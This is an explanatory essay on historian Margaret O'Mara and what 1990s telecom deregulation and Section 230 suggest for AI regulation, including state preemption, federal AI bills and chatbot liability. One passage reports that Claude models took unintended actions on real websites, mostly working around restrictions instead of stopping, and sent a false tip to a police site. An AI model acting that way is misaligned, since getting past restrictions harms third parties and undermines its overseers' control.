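# Margaret O'Mara's historical analogies for regulating artificial intelligence

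## Who Margaret O'Mara is and what she has said about AI

Margaret O'Mara is an American historian who studies how the US technology industry and the federal government have shaped each other. She teaches at the University of Washington, where her chair in American history is named after Scott and Dorothy Bullitt, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Margaret O'Mara*.

Her subject bears on artificial intelligence because American lawmakers have had to make rules for a fast-moving technology before. In the 1990s, Congress and the Clinton administration chose light-touch regulation for the commercial internet, with few binding rules and most decisions left to markets and industry self-regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened telephone, cable and broadcasting markets to competition. Section 230, enacted the same year, shields online services from most liability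 for content that other people supply. Technology companies later became one of the strongest lobbies in Washington. O'Mara has written and spoken about the industry's politics for years but has said far less about AI, so readers mostly have to infer lessons for AI from what she says about older technologies.

### From the Clinton campaign to *The Code*

O'Mara grew up in Little Rock, Arkansas, in the same neighborhood as Bill and Hillary Clinton, and joined Bill Clinton's presidential campaign after graduating from Northwestern University in 1992. She started in the correspondence office, where she operated the machine that signed his letters. She then held junior jobs on economic policy, first with the transition team and then in the West Wing, before moving to the Department of Health and Human Services. From the mid-1990s she worked for Vice President Al Gore.

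O'Mara worked for Gore "but not on tech policy", she told the interviewer Robin Lindley in History News Network's *Investigating Technology and the Remaking of America*. Gore led the administration's work on rules for the internet, but O'Mara worked on the Empowerment Zone program, which offered tax breaks and other federal help to poor urban neighborhoods that lenders had long avoided. She therefore writes about the internet law of the 1990s as a historian who worked in the same administration on a different policy.

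O'Mara came to study technology by accident. As a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, she planned to write about poverty and federal economic development in the 1950s, but found that the biggest program of that kind was military spending, which "was not an economic development policy at all". That discovery led to her first book, *Cities of Knowledge* (2005), and then to *The Code: Silicon Valley and the Remaking of America* (2019), which made her a regular commentator on the technology industry.

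O'Mara argues in *The Code* that government helped create Silicon Valley and continued to support it. She describes this support in the interview with History News Network. Fred Terman, an engineer at Stanford, saw that federal research money was coming and rebuilt the curriculum and laboratories to attract it. The Defense Department encouraged its contractors to spread out their plants so that one Soviet bomb could not destroy a whole company, and Lockheed moved its missile and space division to Sunnyvale. Lockheed remained the Valley's largest employer through the 1980s, which few people remember, partly because nearly all its work there was secret. Later, Congress changed the tax code in the industry's favor, and the immigration reform of 1965 let in many of the people who would found and staff its companies.

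Much of this support reached the industry indirectly, through contracts with private firms and universities. O'Mara thinks that is why so many people in the Valley credit their success to government staying out of the way. She called this "collective amnesia" in KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, a podcast episode from April 2025.

Washington paid for much of the early Valley through spending such as missile contracts, but this does not show that legal restraints are good for innovation. O'Mara even counts low taxes and loose rules among the ways government helped. A case for regulation needs an example of a restraint that helped, and she gave one on KQED. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor, the basic component of every microchip, in 1947. The Justice Department opened an antitrust case against AT&T in 1949, and the 1956 settlement required the company to license its patents to all applicants.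 Chip firms in California could then build on the invention. O'Mara said that without that condition "we would not have silicon in the Valley." This credits one settlement with a great deal, but her argument needs only the weaker claim that the government restrained a dominant company and a new industry grew up using its technology. She concludes that involving regulators does not kill innovation, but that leaving all the power with a few companies would.

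She is more reserved about what lawmakers should do. When Lindley asked her in 2019 about monopoly, disinformation and privacy, she said the choice was up to lawmakers and compared the moment to the struggles a century earlier over railroads, oil and steel.

### How much of her record concerns AI

*Essays, articles, & op-eds*, a list on O'Mara's website, includes more than forty pieces going back to 2008. Only one, "Big Tech, But Bigger" (March 2024), is plainly about AI. In it, O'Mara (2024) argues that the AI boom will strengthen the companies that already dominate the industry, whereas the internet boom disrupted the incumbents of its time. Several others deal with internet platforms and how to govern them, including "How Antitrust Laws Can Save Silicon Valley" (July 2019) and "The Social Media Machine Will Rage On" (November 2020). The title closest to the question of AI rules is "Letting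 the Internet Regulate Itself Was a Good Idea -- In the 1990s", published in *The New York Times* in July 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The rest of the list covers subjects ranging from Seattle housing and remote work to presidential elections.

The proportions are similar in her broadcasts and interviews. O'Mara's *Speaking & media* lists roughly sixty up to November 2025, and two have AI in the title. One is a *Marketplace* segment from February 2025 on whether the Chinese company DeepSeek would cost American AI its early lead. The other is *Is AI the new electricity?*, a July 2025 podcast from the Seattle public radio station KUOW. KUOW credits the comparison in the title to Brad Smith of Microsoft, and brought O'Mara in to look for lessons in the spread of electricity.

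In other appearances, O'Mara has discussed related topics but not AI regulation itself. In August 2024 she discussed the growth of technology lobbying with the journalist Brody Mullins on Center for Humane Technology's *Tech's Big Money Campaign is Getting Pushback* (2024). In January 2025 she talked about the industry's history with the White House on Bloomberg TV. One quotation from the KQED episode could be mistaken for a comment on AI. The host, Morgan Sung, mentions "everything happening now with AI", and the next words in the transcript are O'Mara's: "This isn't what we signed up for." But O'Mara is talking about privacy and the shortage of women in venture capital in the years after Obama left office.

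The release date of Scholars Strategy Network's *The Past and Future of Big Tech* can also mislead. It came out in April 2024, well into the AI boom, but its interview with O'Mara dates from September 2021.

On June 8, 2026, New Books Network released *Margaret O'Mara on the Clintons, Tech, and Memory*, her only listed conversation in *I Heart 90s History*, a podcast series about the 1990s. The hosts introduced her as someone with "a front row seat to the Clinton campaign" who became an expert on the history of information technology. Their description does not mention AI, so her fullest public judgment of AI itself remains one she gave in 2023.

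### The 2023 interview

*The Washington Post* spoke to O'Mara a few months after ChatGPT's release, when Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, was comparing AI with nuclear weapons. An extract appears in History News Network's *O'Mara*. She was calmer than Harris and said that every wave of computing since the first all-digital machine had met the same mixture of "fascination and fear". She said AI "isn't going to be the singular force that changes everything", though the models of the day could automate some everyday tasks, eliminate some kinds of jobs, solve some problems and make others worse.

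O'Mara still had concerns about chatbots. She thought the harm they do depends on how companies design, release and sell them, and that talk of "robot overlords" clouded the judgment of both users and builders. She worried about the competition between Microsoft and Google, which were each hurrying to be first with an AI-enabled search engine, because "that's when things get broken".

Both opinions fit her earlier work. In a 2019 essay, quoted in University of Washington's *The Church of Techno-Optimism*, she defined techno-optimism as the belief that "technology and technologists are building the future" and that everyone else, including government, must catch up. A historian who has watched several waves of such optimism will tend to discount the next one. She also told History News Network that she lacks the detailed grasp of the science that historians trained in science and technology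 have. Her forecast of how far AI would go is therefore based on how people have greeted new machines in the past, not on a study of what AI could do.

Events have gone against her on that point. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries one of the Millennium Prizes in mathematics. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The following month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). The phrase "solve some problems" does strictly cover these results, but few readers in 2023 would have taken it to include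 problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

Her expectations for work have held up better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics (November 2026) reported in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Losses for some workers in some occupations are about what she predicted, but it is too early to conclude that she was right. She told History News Network that the internet had existed for more than twenty years before it opened to commerce. Modest effects on employment less than four years after ChatGPT are likewise weak evidence of AI's eventual effects.

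In 2023, O'Mara saw the AI race as a contest between two companies and their search engines, but it has since extended beyond them. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic, which barely figured in public discussion when she spoke, released Claude Fable 5.2. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that the model set a record on an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Eight days after the release, Epoch found that OpenAI's newest model had roughly matched it.

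AI failures have also occurred, although it is harder to show that racing caused them. "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (Anthropic, October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune (October 2026), in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", reported that one Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the error took two months to come to light. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. O'Mara was worried about companies that rush products to market, but these failures happened during testing and internal use, and could have happened to a company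 with no rivals. They are evidence that the models are hard to control, but only weak evidence that competition is to blame.

But a company in the middle of the race can still stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release a model in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, Reuters (September 2026) reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports".

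The better support for O'Mara comes from the companies' own leaders. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that anyone wanting to pass a limit first prove that adequate safeguards are in place ("OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", The Next Web, November 2026). A company that felt free to set its own pace would have much less need of an agreement with its rivals.

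## Telecommunications deregulation and the light-touch internet policy of the 1990s

Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996 mainly to settle a fight among telephone companies, and the internet takes up little of its 128 pages.

### What the Telecommunications Act changed

The fight went back to the breakup of AT&T in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, and seven regional companies, the "Baby Bells", took over local service, each with a monopoly in its area. A court settlement barred the Baby Bells from long distance, equipment manufacturing and "information services". A Bell that wanted an exception had to persuade one federal judge, Harold Greene, and the companies filed thousands of requests. Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, a collection of essays from the American Enterprise Institute, writes that the long-distance companies worried about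 the fees they paid the Bells to connect calls, which made up about 45% of their costs, while the Bells feared that those companies would build around their networks and that the law would stop the Bells from responding.

Congress replaced the court's restrictions with new rules. Local telephone companies lost their exclusive rights and had to connect rivals' calls, lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices, and let rivals resell their services. In return, a Baby Bell could offer long-distance service once it convinced the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that its local market was open.

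The Act also let telephone companies sell television, stopped local governments from keeping cable companies out of telecommunications, phased out some controls on cable prices and allowed radio companies to merge. States could no longer prohibit a company from offering telecommunications service, an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A charge on phone bills would help connect schools and libraries to the internet. The Act's two provisions on online speech were a ban on indecent material, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1997, and Section 230.

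It passed with 91 votes in the Senate and 414 in the House, and Clinton signed it on February 8, 1996.

Officials foresaw some of what followed. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, recalls a working group that Gore convened from 1993 in his contribution to Jamison's collection. Its members expected digital technology to merge computing with communications, and Gore decided that the internet would be the "information superhighway". Congress acted on a similar expectation when it let each industry enter the others' markets.

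Lawmakers did not foresee that some of those markets would disappear. Long distance stopped being a separate product once mobile companies sold bundles of minutes for calls to anywhere. AT&T gave up competing for local customers in 1997 and proposed a merger with Southwestern Bell, one of the Baby Bells. Hundt called the idea "unthinkable", and the companies dropped it. Southwestern Bell later bought what was left of AT&T for a tenth of the price and took the AT&T name.

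Hundt acknowledges that he and his colleagues wrongly expected cheap online publishing to keep markets competitive. They did not see that a platform becomes more valuable as more people join it, which favors the largest platforms. He says they also did not expect social media to dominate the internet or the stock market boom that ended in 2000 to be so large.

### What the 1997 Framework asked of government

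A year later, on July 1, 1997, the Clinton administration set out its internet policy in the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which eighteen agencies had prepared under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president. Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter.

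The Clinton administration asked governments to let the private sector lead and to encourage self-regulation. It said that any necessary laws should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple", and that officials should not assume rules for telephones and broadcasting would fit the internet. It also wanted the same principles to apply across state and national borders. Clinton told the heads of federal agencies to follow these principles in any future action on electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

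The light-touch policy meant no tariffs on digital goods, no new taxes on internet commerce, and filters and voluntary ratings instead of content rules. The administration still wanted copyright treaties, a uniform commercial code for electronic contracts, and government action against fraud and monopoly.

The *Framework* rested on a judgment about lawmakers' ability to understand a technology, foresee its effects, and pass and update laws in time. It argued that technology and business were changing so fast that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially rules tied to a particular technology.

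The drafters anticipated one of the internet's main problems. They warned that the network made personal information easy to collect and reuse, and they promised to reconsider if industry failed to protect privacy. But their foresight was of little use because they set no deadline for acting and no test for deciding that self-regulation had failed. Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998, but more than twenty years later it still had not passed a general law on what companies could collect.

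### Why both parties left the internet alone

O'Mara attributes the light regulation of the 1990s more to politics than to ignorance. In her 2021 interview with Scholars Strategy Network, she said that the centrist Democrats in the White House and the conservative Republicans running Congress agreed on very little, but they did agree that Silicon Valley's companies should be "left alone to grow as much as possible."

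O'Mara gave several reasons for the light-touch policy. Gore and the Republican Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, were both enthusiastic about technology. Democrats had by then adopted much of the deregulatory thinking of the Reagan era. Internet companies were tiny beside the telephone giants, so leaving them alone looked like helping the underdog. Politicians also hoped that the internet would spread economic growth and reduce inequality.

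O'Mara is fairly forgiving about what lawmakers understood. Their biggest worry was that children would find pornography online, which she calls legitimate because so much of the early internet was pornography. She points out that Mark Zuckerberg was in sixth grade when the Act passed. The business of tracking users and selling their attention to advertisers came later, with Google and then Facebook.

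People who understood the technology far better than Congress made similar mistakes. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, campaigned in the early 1990s for an open internet on which everyone would have a voice. When O'Mara interviewed him for *The Code* in around 2017, he told her, "we were just so naive." That weakens any argument that better-informed legislators would have foreseen social media.

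Other participants support much of her account. Hundt recalls that the bill's deregulatory label let Republicans and business-friendly Democrats agree on it, and that many members saw the issues as merely technical. But Adam Thierer, who followed the bill as an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, thinks Congress protected the internet largely by writing a backward-looking law about older industries. If that is right, Congress spared the internet in 1996 partly through inattention, and the deliberate choice to do so came with the *Framework*.

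O'Mara did not draw this distinction in the interview. She mentioned the Act only briefly and left out both the bargain over telephone competition and the *Framework*. She also did not discuss AI, so any lesson for AI from this account is someone else's inference. However, the title of her 2019 essay called self-regulation a good idea "in the 1990s", which suggests that she saw the policy as right for its time but no longer right.

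By 2021 O'Mara thought Congress was learning. She praised a package of five House bills on the power of technology companies as "very informed by scholarship", though she warned that the companies were spending heavily on lobbying. She found it hard to imagine that the status quo would last. Although legislators understood the industry much better than they had in 1996, they could not pass the most important of the five bills. The only one that became law dealt with the fees companies pay when they notify the government of a merger.

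### Four lessons for AI from the same law

Four veterans of telecommunications policy have drawn lessons for AI from this period.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under Barack Obama, argues in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". He would therefore regulate how powerful companies behave and leave the technical details open. Companies that control chips, cloud computing or leading models would have to offer them to others, including competitors, on fair terms. An expert agency would handle matters such as safety audits and consumer protection.

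Hundt sees close parallels between 1996 and today and wants an Artificial Intelligence Commission, modeled partly on the FCC he ran. Jamison attributes the Act's success to its removal of legal barriers and blames its failures on officials who tried to manage competition. He warns against regulating AI by categories of model, use or industry. Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues most strongly for restraint. In 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, he said that the internet was largely "born free" and called the light-touch policy one of the great successes of our lifetimes.

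The rules on leasing local networks support Jamison and Thierer's position. The FCC had to define the parts of a telephone network and set a price for each. Three of its main orders ran to 1,575 pages, according to Thierer, and years of lawsuits followed. Many companies that relied on leased lines grew quickly and then vanished. Even Hundt accepts that the Act never produced the planned competition between local and long-distance companies.

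This record raises doubts about Wheeler's plan to open chips and models to competitors on fair terms, which closely resembles the leasing rules. His praise of Congress for not trying to predict the path of technology is only partly deserved, because Congress kept separate laws for telephone, cable, mobile and broadcasting just as the differences between them were fading.

Dial-up internet access, by contrast, benefited from FCC rules. In the mid-1990s most people reached the internet through an ordinary telephone line owned by a Baby Bell. The FCC let internet providers use those lines without paying the Bells anything extra. As many as 5,000 local providers sprang up, Hundt writes, and by December 1996 America Online was selling unlimited access for $19.95 a month. Jamison similarly says that the FCC created the conditions for the web by accident through earlier rules that required telephone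 companies to open their lines to data services.

The internet started out free partly because regulators restrained the companies that owned the wires, which Thierer left out of his testimony. O'Mara found the same pattern in the AT&T settlement of 1956. The dial-up rule probably worked better than the leasing rules because it was simple. It barred the Bells from charging, whereas leasing required officials to price a whole network piece by piece.

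The history of mobile telephones offers some support to both camps. Jamison notes that the 1996 Act left mobile service largely unregulated, and that mobile service became the main way most Americans communicate. But the FCC had already shaped the industry under a 1993 law. It auctioned the airwaves and capped how much any one company could buy in each area, so that at least five companies would compete. It later set a very low price for connecting a mobile call to a landline, and then left retail prices and technical standards to the market.

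Thierer's economic evidence does not establish that light-touch policy caused the digital sector's growth. He cites the sector's gross output of more than $4 trillion and its 8.9 million jobs in 2022, but these figures measure only its size. The United States also had the federal research money, universities and defense contracts that O'Mara describes, most of which came before the light-touch policy. Thierer contrasts America with Europe, which he says ruined its technology sector through overregulation, but Europe differed in many other ways.

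Jamison attributes the huge size of today's companies mostly to customers' choices. That reasonably describes Google in its early years, but it fits the Baby Bells badly because they began as local monopolies and then bought one another. Hundt's FCC unsuccessfully urged the Justice Department to limit those mergers.

Hundt is judging his own record, and he partly admits a problem with his proposal for an AI commission. The FCC of the 1990s had excellent staff and broad powers but still failed to foresee social media or create a way to adapt to it. An AI commission might do better, but expertise alone would not guarantee that.

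The episodes support a few simple rules for companies that control something everyone else needs, and a good deal of freedom for the rest. Whether this approach helps with AI depends on whether AI has an equivalent of the telephone line. Wheeler thinks that chips, cloud computing and models could all be chokepoints. But he also expects models to become a commodity as competitors catch up, which would weaken the case for forcing companies to share them.

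### The moratorium and the federal AI bills

The concern that lawmakers are too slow has returned with AI, but it does not settle what Congress should do, because people have used it to support different policies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that works on AI governance, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He used this premise to support a federal bill and a market of independent verifiers. Magaziner's team had used much the same premise to argue for holding back, and Wheeler uses it to argue for regulating conduct.

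In October 2024, Rinehart (2024) lamented in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* that the consensus behind the *Framework* was gone, and found it inconceivable that any leader would propose a similar framework. About seven months later, a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a bolder measure than the *Framework*. Thierer supported a moratorium as a "learning period" that would spare small companies from a patchwork of state rules. States had introduced most of that year's more than 1,000 AI bills, and he argued that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already covered AI's harms.

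Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority but may contain only budget matters. To get around that limit, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, which states would receive only if they complied, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and it has not become law. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

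The precedents of the 1990s give the moratorium limited support. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state barriers to competition but put detailed federal rules in their place, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state laws while Congress had no general AI law of its own. Thierer's closest precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, but it was narrow and only stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. Congress also made that law permanent in 2016, so a pause "to learn" may last much longer than the word "pause" suggests.

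In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to use broadband money as leverage against states with laws it considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on judges, Congress, and how much states need the money.

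States meanwhile kept legislating. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan that would require major AI developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing risk. California and New York enacted theirs before the end of 2025. These laws leave much of the technical content to the companies, which makes them less likely to go out of date but also easier to satisfy without reducing risk.

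In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the White House began to take AI's security risks more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities alarmed officials, in April 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a long draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thought it overrode so many state laws that it would do more harm than good as written.

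The two sponsors then turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). This version had a narrower preemption clause. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, but left states most of their power over how people use AI.

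"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a large change in Congress from the moratorium of 2025.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

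All three bills would create a regulator, so they are closer to Hundt's advice than to Thierer's. Congress would not have to foresee every danger itself, but officials in the Commerce Department would have to recognize dangers in time.

*Congress moves at tech pace* praised the seven weeks between the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the introduced bill, which is fast for Congress. The overall pace is harder to judge, because introducing a bill is easier than passing one. Congress began work on the Telecommunications Act in 1993, lost the first version when control of both chambers changed hands in the 1994 election, and finished in 1996.

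Even after a law passes, it takes time to work. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. In 1996 the FCC also gave itself 18 months to write about four dozen sets of rules, and Hundt says it finished early. Telephone companies challenged the rules up to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1999, and the FCC was still rewriting them in 2003.

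## Section 230 and legal immunity for technology companies

Judges could apply Section 230's few paragraphs directly, without an agency writing rules for it. A 1997 ruling gave the provision much of its present scope.

### What the provision says and why Congress wanted it

The main clause of Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Someone defamed in a post can therefore sue its author, but not the site that carries it. A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith. Federal prosecutors can still bring criminal charges against a service, and copyright owners can still sue it.

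Before 1996, courts held a newspaper liable for what it printed, but held a bookshop liable for a libelous book only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the book contained. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe, an online service that did not review what appeared on its forums, like a bookshop. Four years later a state judge treated its rival Prodigy like a newspaper because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards, where an anonymous user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud.

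The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result the "moderator's dilemma". A company that tried to moderate its forums took on more legal risk than one that ignored them. Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to fraud, so the ruling could also have scared services into deleting accusations that had some basis.

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 in response. Cox writes in *Section 230*, a retrospective on the law, that it began as a separate bill opposing the Communications Decency Act, the Senate's plan to ban indecent material online. Wyden shared the worry behind the ban. According to a Fox News article on the law's history, he said in the 1990s that his children had found chat rooms that "make their middle age parents cringe", but he feared that censorship would spoil much of the internet's promise. Cox wanted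 parents and individuals, not the government, to control what children saw.

Congress passed both the ban and the immunity as parts of the Telecommunications Act. In June 1997, the Supreme Court held in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* that the ban violated the First Amendment because it would keep adults from speech they had a right to send and receive. The challengers had contested only the rules on indecent and "patently offensive" material, so Section 230 stayed in force.

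Later that year a federal appeals court decided how far Section 230's immunity extended. Someone had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Furious strangers called him day and night. Zeran complained to the company and later sued it for being slow to remove the posts and for letting new ones appear. The court ruled against him, holding that Section 230 protected America Online even after it knew about the posts. This gave the company more legal protection than bookshops had ever had.

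Critics disagree about whether Congress or the courts went wrong. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described both views in *Learning From Section 230*, his Senate testimony of March 2026. Some critics think the clause on good-faith moderation would have been enough, and that judges could have worked out the rest case by case. Others think the law was defensible until the *Zeran* decision and later rulings stretched it to cover recommendation algorithms and product design. If the courts were at fault, Congress could perhaps grant a new immunity for AI safely by drafting it more tightly, but better drafting would not help if the broad immunity itself was the mistake.

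There is little evidence of O'Mara's own view of Section 230. Her approval of self-regulation in the 1990s does not show whether she thinks the provision suited a small industry or should change now that platforms are large.

### A false accusation from a user and from a chatbot

Suppose a user of a neighborhood forum falsely writes that a local dentist bills patients for work never done, and the dentist sues the forum for defamation. A judge would ask whether the forum is an online service, whether the lawsuit treats it as the publisher of the accusation, and whether someone else provided the accusation. All three answers are yes, so the forum wins, probably before any trial. Under *Zeran*, it wins even if the dentist had complained and the forum had done nothing. The dentist can still sue the user, but must first find out who the user is.

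Representative Jay Obernolte explained Section 230 to Fox News by comparing a website to a billboard in a hallway. If a passer-by pins up a note accusing Obernolte of beating his wife, the billboard's owner is not responsible for the note. The comparison works as long as the owner only supplies the board. A forum whose staff added the accusation to a user's post would be partly responsible for creating it and would lose its immunity.

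If a patient asks a chatbot whether the dentist is honest and the chatbot composes the same accusation, its maker would have trouble with the judge's last question. The patient supplied only a name and a question, so it is hard to say who else provided the accusation. Carson argues that the company selected the training data, tuned the model and set the conditions under which it runs, so the output is not information provided by "another". The words "in whole or in part" support his argument, because the company can lose its immunity without being the only author.

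The general view is that Section 230 does not cover what chatbots write, according to *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026). Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both told *The Washington Post* in March 2023 that they did not think it did.

A company could still claim immunity. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because an automatically generated search extract ran together two neighboring court cases and made it look as if he had been involved in one about indecency with a child. Google won, although no human author had put those words together. A chatbot that searches the web and repeats the forum post with a link to it is much like that search engine. If the patient had typed out the accusation and asked only for better grammar, the patient would be the source. Cases are harder when a model blends several people's complaints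 into an accusation that none of them made. The company could say it was only passing on what others wrote, but the false part would have come from the model.

Carson therefore wants Congress to settle the matter before judges broaden the law again, and he supports a 2023 Senate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. He would leave forums' immunity unchanged. If the patient copied the chatbot's accusation onto the neighborhood forum, the forum could still be immune even though the chatbot's maker would not be.

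Without immunity, the company has to defend itself in court, but the dentist may still lose. A journalist got a false answer from ChatGPT that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. Schonander and MacCarthy report that other defamation and wrongful-death cases against AI companies are under way and that one has been settled.

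### Whether early immunity was a mistake

Only 16% of Americans had internet access when Congress passed Section 230, and Google did not exist. Carson thinks Congress should never have given such a young industry broad immunity, because nobody could know what the immunity would protect. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning a law that decides who governs an industry rather than how it is governed. Once it was in place, courts stopped developing rules for the harms platforms caused, federal law overrode states' attempts to do so, and Congress could not agree on a replacement.

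There is good evidence that immunity is hard to withdraw. In *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, Stanger (2024) argued for repeal and supported a bipartisan bill that would have ended Section 230 on December 31, 2025, but the law is still in force. Republican Senator Lindsey Graham and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have both attacked what they call its absolute protection for social media companies. Yet the main exception Congress has made since 1996 is a 2018 law that allows some lawsuits over sex trafficking.

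This is partly because the two parties want opposite changes. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* explains that Democrats mostly want changes that would make platforms remove more harmful material, while many Republicans think platforms already remove too much conservative speech. A majority may favor changing Section 230 without agreeing on any particular change. This weakens Carson's analogy a little, because an immunity for AI companies whose models break into computer systems, for example, would not divide the parties over speech in the same way and so might be easier to repeal. The companies it protected would still have a great deal of money to spend on keeping it.

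Carson also calls the consequences of Section 230 "nearly uncorrectable", which is a bit strong. Schonander and MacCarthy note that plaintiffs have begun to get around the immunity by suing over addictive or dangerous product design instead of what users posted, and some courts have let them. But this took almost thirty years, and it does little for people harmed in the meantime.

Carson says that preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement would amount to immunity, because states could no longer apply their tort and consumer protection law to AI. That is true of a broadly worded ban, but Thierer's case for a moratorium relied on existing laws. Under a ban that left those laws in force, the dentist could still sue, and states would lose only the power to write new rules for AI.

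Wyden, now a senator, still defends the law he helped write. "To get rid of (Section) 230, you're going to have to roll over me," he said in 2026, as Fox News reported. He credits the hands-off approach with helping Wikipedia and the social network Bluesky to develop. Without the immunity, Meta could pay lawyers and moderators to deal with every complaint, but a volunteer-written encyclopedia could not, and its easiest response would be to delete whatever anyone objected to. Turner Lee and Davis (2025), in *Examining Section 230's impact on Black Americans*, credit the immunity with helping Black Americans to organize, speak and start businesses online, though they also link it to harassment, discrimination and violence.

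Wyden defends Section 230 for services that carry other people's speech. That defense does not justify protecting chatbots, and he does not claim it does. Lawmakers could consistently keep Section 230 for a neighborhood forum while refusing any such protection to a company whose model made up an accusation.

The Cato Institute (2026) goes further, arguing that preserving a "stable speech-protective liability framework" as generative AI develops is essential to American leadership in innovation and free expression. A version of the moderator's dilemma could arise. A company that faced a lawsuit over every false sentence might train its chatbot to say nothing about any living person, including true things that a patient would want to know about a dentist. But defamation law already requires a plaintiff to prove more than a mistake, as the court found in Walters, so this danger does not by itself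 justify immunity.

Congress could also attach conditions to immunity, which it did not do for hosting in 1996. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. VentureBeat reported that, in return, developers would have to publish information about their training data, test results and known failures, and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose the protection. The doctor or lawyer would remain liable to patients or clients. This answers part of Carson's objection, since a company would have to keep meeting the conditions to stay immune, but Congress would still be deciding early who should be liable for harms it cannot yet predict.

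### Developer liability in the SAFE AI Act draft

Other proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, defines an AI system as a "covered product" (text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee) and would let people bring product liability claims over it. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026 to help third parties sue AI developers.

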